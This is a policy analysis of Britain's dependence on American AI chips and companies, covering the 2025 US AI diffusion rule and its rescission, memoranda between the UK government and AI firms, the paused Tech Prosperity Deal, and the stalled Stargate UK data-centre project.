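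China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier. The strict rules for them did not change, and the bureau would normally refuse a licence.

Every other country was in the middle group, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Each had a cap on the chips it could import under licence between 2025 and 2027. The bureau would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its cap raised to as much as double the original.

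A buyer in the middle group could import a small, capped amount each year without a licence. The bureau counted all of a parent company's subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company couldn't increase its allowance by setting up more of them.

### What the cap meant in chips

The bureau measured both limits in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. AI calculations consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. TPP is defined as

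TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is how many trillion of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second at its theoretical best, and bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the numbers multiplied. The 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, one can take the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, in trillions of operations per second, and multiply it by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

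Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its fastest version, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule disregards this higher figure. The middle-group cap was 790 million TPP per country over three years, equivalent to almost exactly 50,000 H100s. The small-order limit was 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. Officials probably chose the limits in H100s and then converted them to TPP, since both are round numbers when counted in H100s.

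Stargate UK, a data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in September 2025, illustrates the value of Britain's status. Its first phase was set at 8,000 accelerators, and its full size could reach 31,000. The table gives the totals at both sizes for the H100 and for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | TPP per chip | 8,000 chips | 31,000 chips |
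|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 127 million (16% of the cap) | 491 million (62%) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 288 million (36%) | 1,116 million (141%) |

If Britain had been in the middle group, the full project would have used more than half of the national cap with the older chips and exceeded it with the newer ones. Meeting the government's goal for public research computing would take roughly 110,000 of the accelerators used in Isambard-AI, which are closely related to the H100. That is more than twice the cap, although the goal is for 2030 and the cap covered only the years to 2027.

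These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of top-tier status, because Britain would have had ways around the cap even in the middle group. Government assurances could have doubled the cap to 1,580 million TPP, more than enough for all 31,000 B200s, and approved companies could have imported chips outside it. But either route would have required ministers or companies to ask the US government for something, and it could have asked for something in return. The main benefit of the top tier may have been that Britain did not have to negotiate for chips.

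### Validated end users

The bureau called the approved companies "validated end users". It offered two versions of this status to data-centre owners that met its security standards, which included vetting staff and reporting twice a year on where their chips were.

A company in the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. It could then hold chips totalling 633 million TPP in early 2025 (40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (320,000). These chips did not count towards the country's cap. The bureau intended the allowance to keep such companies' clusters about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

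Only companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries with a single approval. Companies with this status could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

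An American cloud company with universal status that owned a million identical accelerators would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as India. Britain had no limit of its own, so it could in principle have hosted all of the other 500,000. A British company with universal status would have faced the same 25% and 7% limits, but would not have had to keep any chips in the United States.

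The 50% rule could have affected Britain more than the limits on British companies would have, because every chip a hyperscaler installed in Britain would have counted towards the half it could place abroad. But Britain's share of the world's AI compute is so small that it could have grown a great deal before this rule constrained it.

### What Britain received, and on what conditions

Britain's top-tier status let companies buy any number of advanced accelerators for use there without a licence, but only if they and their ultimate parent companies were headquartered in top-tier countries. A British, American or Japanese company with a data centre in Wales would have qualified. A Gulf company would not, but it could have applied for a licence, which the bureau would normally have approved because the site was in Britain.

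Buyers who qualified had to sign a one-off certificate, whose wording appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in a database of AI laws. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to anyone from outside the top tier, or to any user or use that American export law prohibits. It also promised not to rent them to an organisation from outside the top tier for training a model above the rule's frontier threshold. The seller had to send the certificate to the bureau only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP or more in total, about 16,000 H100s. The seller would therefore have had to send it for a British site with 31,000 H100s, but not for one with 8,000.

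The promise about renting gave the American government some say over whom British cloud companies could serve. Without American permission, a British provider couldn't have let a Brazilian laboratory train a frontier model on its machines, even if Parliament had not objected, though it could have let the laboratory run existing models on them.

Britain's place in the top tier came from a list in an American regulation, and no treaty guaranteed it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau can change its rules without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments. It used that power to issue the diffusion rule, which took legal effect the same day, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The bureau could have removed Britain from the list in the same way.

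### From chips to model weights

The rule also imposed export controls on AI model weights, the first such controls according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help, and can more easily remove its safeguards. Thieves can also steal weights by copying them, which they cannot do with chips.

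The control applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Performing that many would take 8,000 H100s about a year at 40% of their rated speed, or 31,000 about three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a rough guide to a model's abilities, and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

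Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, and the bureau would normally have refused one if the recipient was headquartered outside the top tier. Companies headquartered in Britain were exempt and could have kept the weights in Britain or most other countries if the facility met American security standards.

For a country hoping to develop its own frontier models, the most far-reaching part of the control was its coverage of weights produced abroad. It would have applied to the weights of any closed model above the threshold that a company had trained outside the United States on chips subject to American export controls. A British start-up that trained such a model in Bristol, with British staff and money, would still have needed the American government's permission to install it on an Indian customer's servers, and would probably have been refused. Dependence on American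 chips would thus have given the American government authority over British models trained on them.

The control did not cover remote use of a model. The bureau said it was placing no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, which is how nearly all British customers use American models, so the diffusion rule would not have cut them off even if Britain had been in the middle group. The directive that interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 went further in this respect than the 2025 weight controls.

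### The rescission and the rules since

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Steptoe reports that the administration justified the decision by saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The diplomatic complaint makes most sense for countries in the middle group, which had learned that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours, while Britain, in the top tier, had little reason to object.

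Three guidance documents accompanied the announcement, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One covered chips used to train AI models, another covered preventing the diversion of chips, and the third covered how an existing prohibition in American export law applies to advanced Chinese chips. The third gave British companies another reason to avoid Huawei's accelerators.

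Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the department promised a replacement rule but did not give a date or describe its contents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put the formal repeal on its list of planned regulations. AGORA lists the old rule as defunct, but eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the top-tier exemption on 7 August 2026. The regulations still exempted Britain from a licence requirement that officials were not enforcing.

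Since November 2023, a separate provision had required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were delivered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the diffusion rule had folded the part covering the most powerful chips into its worldwide requirement. Companies therefore asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, and on 31 May 2026 the bureau replied that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that the requirement also covers these companies' subsidiaries.

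Under this guidance, a British or American company could buy accelerators for a British data centre without a licence or a certificate, subject to the usual bans on prohibited users and uses. A Chinese company with a data centre in London needed a licence. The guidance returned most buyers in Britain to their position before January 2025, which was slightly more convenient than the top tier.

Later American measures have focused more on selling chips than on rationing them. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created the American AI Exports Program. Through it, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for the government to help them sell abroad. The packages still need any licences that export controls require, and the order gives no country a right to buy anything. In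 January 2026 the bureau relaxed its licensing policy for exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, a change that did not directly affect Britain.

The exports programme has a political purpose as well as a commercial one. The order states that other countries should adopt American standards and approaches to governing AI along with American technology. It presents this as a general aim and does not make access to chips depend on it. But the order would still show a British minister that Washington saw exports as a way to influence how other countries govern AI.

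### Was Britain's access safe?

One can read Britain's place in the top tier as a sign that its access to chips was secure. American officials sorted countries by how far they trusted them with AI hardware, and they put Britain in the top group, with no cap on chip purchases. The next administration disagreed with its predecessor on most AI policy and dropped the rule, but it did not restrict British purchases either. American companies that wanted to build in Britain also had good reason to lobby against restrictions.

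On another reading, the episode showed that Britain had access only as long as Washington chose to grant it. The bureau wrote the criteria, judged who met them and set conditions on which customers British companies could serve. It warned that even exports to an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls carried some risk of theft or diversion. Britain's legal position then changed twice in four months, both times without any decision by Britain.

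The second reading is right about the law, but the first is probably a better guide to what Washington was likely to do. The two are compatible because a supplier can have the power to stop deliveries without wanting to use it. The rule shows that the American government could set up the controls needed to threaten a country's chip supply under its existing powers, without a vote in Congress.

The rescission made it harder for Washington to use export licensing quietly as leverage. When every shipment needs a licence or an exemption, officials can put pressure on a country by delaying its applications or hinting that they may revise the list. Without that system, Washington would first have to write a new restriction covering a close ally, and American chipmakers and cloud companies would see it and object. Under the bargaining test, these obstacles make a threat over chips less credible.

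Neither the rule nor the Trump administration's stated reasons for dropping it tied Britain's status to how Britain regulated AI. The two criteria for the top tier concerned diversion and shared security interests. The second was vague enough for a hostile official to argue that a strict British law discouraged firms from using advanced AI, but there is no sign that anyone did.

The European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models, had been in force since August 2024. It applied to every member state, yet France, Germany and eight others were in the top tier, while the rest, including Poland and Portugal, were not. So regulating frontier developers did not keep a country out of the top tier in January 2025, and it does not explain why some members were left out. This is evidence only about the Biden administration, however, and the Trump administration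 has been far more openly hostile to European technology laws.

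## 2025: agreements with American companies and the Tech Prosperity Deal

On 13 January 2025, the day the US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. They included the twentyfold increase in public research computing, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get power and planning permission faster, and a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to win Britain a stake in frontier AI.

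Clifford wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it, but much of the plan depended on persuading foreign companies to build and do research in Britain. He also advised ministers to preserve Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which he saw as an advantage over stricter countries. He gave this advice before Donald Trump returned to office, so it was not a response to pressure from Trump's administration. It fits the simpler explanation that ministers favoured light regulation because they wanted investment and thought strict rules would deter it.

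### What the companies promised

Over the rest of 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies. The table covers five of them, four with American companies and one with Canada's Cohere. All five are voluntary and not legally binding.

| Company | Month in 2025 | Main subjects | Work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
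| Anthropic | February | Public services, AI supply chain, data on AI use | Continued research on capabilities and risks |
| Nvidia | June | University research on telecoms | None mentioned |
| Cohere | June | Public services, fellowships, defence | Possible joint research |
| OpenAI | July | Public services, data centres | Possible programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December | Public services, science, cyber defence | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |

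Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to draw on Anthropic's data about how people use its models across the economy. They also listed securing the supply chain for advanced AI as a subject for future work, but did not say what that would involve. None of the five memoranda comes closer to addressing Britain's dependence, and no company promised to keep supplying Britain if the American government told it to stop.

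Nvidia's accelerators are the product Britain would find hardest to replace, but the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) is about telecoms research. Nvidia intends to give university researchers software, computing and training for work on 6G mobile networks. The memorandum does not cover the supply or price of accelerators for British data centres. The help is probably useful to the researchers, but it also teaches them to work with Nvidia's tools, which can make it harder to switch to another supplier, as with CUDA.

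The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) describes the partnership as a step towards "sovereign AI", by which the parties mean that Britain should keep driving critical research and take an active part in developing the technology. A country could meet that definition even if its public services ran on models that another government can order withdrawn. The infrastructure promises are also loose. OpenAI would help identify ways to deliver the Action Plan's priorities and might take part in AI Growth Zones.

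None of the five memoranda commits Britain to regulate AI, or to refrain from regulating it, in any particular way. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) comes closest, since cooperation on defence under it might include "informing the development of policy positions". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific on data. Its signatories undertake to follow British data protection law and to process no personal data between them without a separate agreement. A frontier AI law would therefore break no published promise to any of these companies. This is only modest evidence that ministers felt free to pass one, because ministers and companies that both expected light regulation would have had little reason to write it down.

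The wording on testing became firmer during the year. In February, Anthropic agreed to continue its research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests frontier models. In July, OpenAI and DSIT wrote only that their cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. In December, Google DeepMind committed to giving AISI priority access to its frontier models, but the parties did not define "priority", so it is unclear whether AISI would see a model before release or how long it would have to test it. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research agreement covering shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the written reasoning that models produce.

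DSIT's partner in the Google DeepMind memorandum is legally Google LLC, an American company based in Mountain View, California. The memorandum runs for 36 months, and Google could end AISI's access during a dispute over regulation without breaking any law. A minister who introduced a frontier AI bill might put this voluntary access at risk, but only legislation could require Google to provide it.

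The memoranda led to some practical work. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic describes this as building on the February memorandum, although that document left future purchasing decisions open. DSIT kept signing such agreements into 2026, including one with Cisco in June on AI training (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities*, 2026).

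A month later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to redistribute DSIT's functions across government, according to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Voluntary agreements are vulnerable to changes like this because nobody is legally required to carry them out and the officials who negotiated them may move on.

### The text of the Tech Prosperity Deal

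The Tech Prosperity Deal grew out of trade talks. In May 2025 Britain and the United States announced the Economic Prosperity Deal, a non-binding framework for easing some of the tariffs Trump had imposed that spring. In July Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, argued for a long-term technology partnership too. He told journalists that Britain was not bound by European Union rules and could regulate technology in a "friendly way", though it took online harms and the protection of children seriously (Bloomberg Government, *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says*, 2025). He was offering light regulation as a selling point rather than conceding it under threat.

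Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments in it. Eight concern AI, and the rest cover nuclear energy, quantum technology and other subjects such as telecoms and research security.

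In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart, the governments say they intend to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". This is the passage most relevant to regulation, but they do not define "pro-innovation". The preamble already applies the term to both countries' existing laws, so Britain could claim to be meeting this aim without changing anything. The wording on fusion energy is stronger. There the governments intend to develop "harmonized" policy and regulation, but they do not use that word for AI.

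Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could still shape how British law and regulation develop. An American official who disliked a frontier AI bill could point to the clause and complain that the bill was not pro-innovation. But a British minister could reasonably reply that the governments describe evaluating AI models as a way to encourage adoption in the same document, and that they place all cooperation within the limits of national legislation.

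Under a further clause, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are to develop good practice in measuring AI models and setting standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchange staff. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "refocuses" their partnership on "secure AI innovation". The word "safety" does not appear in the section on AI. Britain had itself replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February. The clause gives neither body a right to test a company's model or to see the other's results.

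The deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. The condition on its start mattered more than anything in the section on AI. The deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, which made cooperation on AI depend on trade. The governments did not say how much progress would be enough or who would judge it. Either government can end the deal by giving written notice and, if they cannot agree on a date, waiting 180 days, but Washington could delay it just by complaining that the trade talks were going too slowly.

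### The pause and the partial restart

The United States used that condition within three months. According to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that the United States had paused the deal. White House science and technology chief Michael Kratsios wrote that work would resume only after Britain made "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The American statement quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) cited Section III of the deal, which contains the condition.

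Newspapers gave more specific reasons. The New York Times, as cited by Reuters, reported that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food restrictions. The Financial Times emphasised rules on food and industrial goods. None of these reported demands concerned a law on frontier AI. Some reports referred more loosely to Britain's approach to "digital regulation", and American negotiators may have raised AI in private, but the public evidence points to older disputes about tax, online content and farming.

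Ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or taxes, though they had been less firm earlier in the year. Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice* reports that during the spring trade talks the government drew up proposals to reduce what American companies paid under the digital tax, and that officials promised to review how the online safety rules were enforced. But the government had left the tax unchanged.

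In January 2026 the two countries reopened work on civil nuclear energy. The following month their officials were discussing a joint summit on fusion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Christy of Reuters. There was less evidence of progress on AI. When an MP asked whether the governments had set a date for formal negotiations, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Trade Agreements* that they were having regular discussions about resuming the deal, but gave no date. On 8 May the trade minister, Chris Bryant, told MPs that the deal was still paused and that its ministerial working group would meet only when cooperation resumed in full (Business and Trade Committee, *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*, 2026).

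Other parts of the trade relationship moved faster. Lentini and Adam (2026), in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, a progress review for BritishAmerican Business, found that by May the United States had opened a 13,000-tonne quota for British beef and the two governments had agreed a text on medicine prices. Most of the technology work had been on hold for months. The United States was holding back AI cooperation until it got trade concessions, but it let trade in beef and medicines go ahead despite the disputes over digital rules.

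*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the technology deal was still only partly revived in October 2026 and that talks on the digital tax and online safety remained stalled.

### How much leverage the deal gave Washington

Linkage means withholding a benefit in one field to win a concession in another. The United States could easily carry out the threat because pausing the deal did it very little harm. The pause did not hurt Britain much either. It delayed joint research, work on standards and staff exchanges, but British customers could still buy chips and use American cloud services and models. The companies' investment pledges were separate private decisions. L in the bargaining test was therefore small. Ten months after the pause, Britain still had both its digital tax and its Online Safety Act.

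A tariff threat seems to have had more effect. In August 2026 the Trump administration warned Britain that its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff", and Britain then signalled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a report that ministers wanted to keep the tax until a global arrangement could replace it, so the concession may prove small. Burnham had also replaced Starmer by then, so the threat may not explain the shift alone. Still, the contrast suggests that Washington has more leverage over Britain through trade in goods than through a research partnership. It could also use that leverage against a British AI law if it objected strongly enough.

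British officials worried about how Washington would react. Burnham had indicated before taking office that he favoured stronger enforcement of technology rules. Days before he became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This is some evidence of anticipatory restraint, because the diplomats expected an American reaction and tried to prevent it. But diplomats often reassure allies before a change of leader, and the PoliticsHome report does not show that they offered to drop the frontier AI bill.

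### Was partnership worth it?

The government's first argument for these agreements is the investment they bring. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. On 11 December 2025, five days before officials confirmed the pause, the UK government (2025) said that the deal was already delivering and had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private technology investment in November alone. The deal required nobody to invest, so it can only have helped by reassuring companies, and it is hard to know how much they would have invested without it. Kirkwood notes that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges linked to the deal.

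The other two benefits are access and influence. Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which helps them study DNA, as well as giving AISI priority access to its frontier models. After the pause, a government spokesperson said Britain still hoped to work with the United States to "help shape the emerging technologies of the future". Britain's claim to influence is strongest on testing, because AISI has skills that developers find useful and Britain can therefore offer them more than its business.

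Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* takes a harsher view of the same documents. It argues that politicians like memoranda because they can make important-sounding announcements without real commitments, and it accuses the government of selling out British talent to large technology companies. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* accepts that British businesses stand to benefit significantly but concludes that the United States gains more. The memoranda support much of this criticism. The companies offered tools, training and expertise, and the skills may stay in Britain, but none of the companies promised that Britain would own a frontier model, a chip design or a data centre as a result.

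Some campaigners feared that Britain had secretly conceded more. At the time of the state visit, Nick Dearden, director of Global Justice Now, said "we don't know what we have given away", Common Dreams reported. He thought technology executives wanted Britain to drop its digital tax and parts of its regulation. The text of the deal contains no such concession. But the tax was among the grievances reported in December, so Dearden was at least partly right about what the American side wanted.

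Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company. Civil servants were already using an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, in Consult, a program that sorts the public's responses to government consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. If ministers consulted on a frontier AI law, software from one of the companies the law would bind could sort the replies. This dependence is fairly weak, since officials make the important decisions themselves and could switch to another model. There is no sign that it has changed a policy.

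By mid-2026 some British politicians were looking for leverage elsewhere. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, advised the next prime minister to improve conditions for business at home and not to exhaust himself haggling for new deals in Washington (Byrne, *Build, don't beg*). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommended building alliances as well as national strengths. Kyle, by then business secretary, had already proposed a technology partnership with the European Union similar to the American one (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). A European partnership could offer joint research and work on standards, so another American pause would do less damage, but it would not reduce Britain's need for American accelerators.

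## September 2025 to 2026: Stargate UK and the other American-backed data centres

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, a plan to run OpenAI's models on chips in British data centres. Microsoft pledged $30 billion for Britain the same day. Two days later, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. OpenAI paused Stargate UK within seven months, citing regulation as one reason. In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of the Essex data centre that was to house its largest British computer. If American investors have leverage over how Britain regulates AI, these cases should show it.

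### Who would build, supply and rent

Nscale installs accelerators in data centres and rents them to other companies. For Stargate UK, it would build and run the sites, Nvidia would supply the chips, and OpenAI would rent them. The partners expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle.

Projects of this kind usually depend on an offtake agreement, in which a customer promises to rent computing capacity for several years and pay for it even if it goes unused. Banks lend against that promise, and the operator uses the loan to buy chips. Nscale could hardly do without such an agreement, because it couldn't pay for tens of thousands of accelerators out of its earnings. It lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026).

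OpenAI had not signed an offtake agreement for Stargate UK. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it undertook only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 accelerators in the first three months of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. This was weaker than a financial option, which would have obliged Nscale to hold the chips ready at an agreed price. OpenAI could withdraw at no cost, and Nscale had no promise of rent to show a lender. Ministers made the commitment sound firmer when they announced, in the UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, that OpenAI would "take" up to 8,000 chips early in 2026.

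Nscale (2025) advertised an overall British commitment of up to 58,640 accelerators. This equals the sum of 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia, and the full 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually want. More than half of the advertised commitment was therefore capacity that no customer had agreed to rent.

### Why the partners called it sovereign

OpenAI intended the British capacity for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. A bank or government department could have used an OpenAI model on servers run by a British company, without sending its records abroad. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control: location, provider and chip vendor. Stargate UK would have been British on the first two and American only on the third. The label therefore had some basis, since Microsoft's own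 data centres in Britain are British only by location.

But the three levels leave out the model, which OpenAI would still have controlled. An American order to OpenAI could have ended the service while every server in Newcastle kept running. The British operator could then have rented the accelerators to customers running freely downloadable models. That would have been a useful fallback, though a department that had built its services around OpenAI's model would have needed time to adapt them.

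Nscale is British, but it also depends on the United States. Microsoft is its biggest customer, with agreements worth $44 billion that run until 2033. In September 2026 Nscale filed to list its shares in New York, and a listing there would give American courts and regulators more power over it.

### The other pledges

Microsoft (2025) promised to spend $30 billion over the four years to 2028. Half is capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. The other half pays for running its British business, including a workforce of 6,000, and Microsoft would presumably have spent much of that anyway. The table lists the pledge alongside the other large projects, but the sums overlap because Microsoft planned to spend part of its money at Loughton.

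| Project | Sum announced | Owner | Chips | Commitment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK | None published | Nscale | 8,000, perhaps 31,000 later | OpenAI would "explore" renting | Paused in April 2026 |
| Loughton, Essex | £2bn | Nscale | 23,040 | Microsoft agreed to rent | Microsoft left in October 2026 |
| Microsoft's whole programme | $30bn (about £22bn) | Microsoft, with partners | More than 23,000 at Loughton, others not specified | Company's own spending plan | Continuing when Microsoft spoke to MPs in February |
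| Lanarkshire | £8.2bn | DataVita and CoreWeave | Not specified | CoreWeave called its decision made | Work under way, power supply in doubt |
| Blyth, Northumberland | £10bn | Blackstone | None announced | "Projected" investment | Opening planned for 2028 |

Blackstone, an American investment firm, owns the Blyth site through Renaissance Land, which applied for planning permission for the first phase in August 2025, according to Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East*. This was before the state visit at which the two governments celebrated the technology pledges. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, already had data centres in Crawley and London by then.

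### The £30 billion headline

Blyth and Cobalt Park form the North East AI Growth Zone, one of five such zones in Britain by April 2026. The government offers developers in the zones help with planning and grid connections, and cheaper energy from 2027. But the business site Verdict reported that several zones, including Culham in Oxfordshire and the one in North Wales, had yet to find a private investor.

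Ministers announced that the North East zone would attract up to £30 billion, with £10 billion from Blackstone and a "potential" £20 billion from unnamed future partners. Even Blackstone's share was uncertain, because the government described it as committed while James Seppala, the chairman of Blackstone Europe, called it "projected". Stargate UK was separate from Blackstone's investment, and OpenAI never gave a figure for it.

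In 2026, The Guardian obtained official records suggesting that Stargate UK was assembled hurriedly before a political announcement, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI had apparently never visited one of the key sites. When Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited Loughton in March, she found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Land records still listed another company as the owner, although Nscale had said it was buying the site. The government had also announced a £1.9 billion contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

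OpenAI was only a possible tenant and had no lease, so it had little reason to visit the site. The more serious finding was about the government. Its technology department admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". It relied on what companies reported about themselves. Without knowing which pledges are firm, ministers can't tell how much they would lose by annoying the companies that made them, and they may well overestimate it.

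In late September 2025 the UK government expected spades "in the ground within weeks" at the two sites, as it said in *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*. Seven months later there was still no planning application for a data centre at Cobalt Park, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

### OpenAI's reasons for the pause

OpenAI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was pausing Stargate UK. The period in which it was to explore renting the first 8,000 chips had ended nine days earlier. OpenAI said it would wait for "the right conditions" on regulation and energy costs before making a long-term investment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). According to Verdict, a spokesperson told Politico that predictable rules, including on copyright, were central to the company's decisions.

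The complaint about energy has substance, because industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Nscale planned 50 megawatts for its 23,040 chips at Loughton, so 31,000 similar chips would draw roughly 67 megawatts, or about 590 million kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. At illustrative prices of 6p per kilowatt-hour abroad and 24p in Britain, that electricity would cost about £35 million a year abroad and £141 million in Britain.

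Chips and buildings cost more than the extra £106 million a year for electricity. If the £2 billion for Loughton covers both chips and buildings, an installation of 31,000 chips would cost about £2.7 billion, or £540 million a year over five years. British electricity would then raise the yearly cost by a little under a fifth. That would matter to a company choosing between sites, but one that badly wanted servers in Britain could probably afford it.

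OpenAI also knew that British power was expensive when it announced the project in September, though the problem had since got worse. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* points out that British industrial power prices were already the highest in Europe before geopolitical tensions pushed them up further.

### What happened in Norway

OpenAI had a similar project with Nscale at Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, which casts some doubt on its explanation for the British pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised Narvik for its "clean, affordable energy", according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* Norway had none of the problems that OpenAI complained of in Britain, yet within a week of the British pause it emerged that OpenAI had not concluded a deal for Narvik either. Bloomberg's *Microsoft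 Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft rented an additional 30,000 chips at the site.

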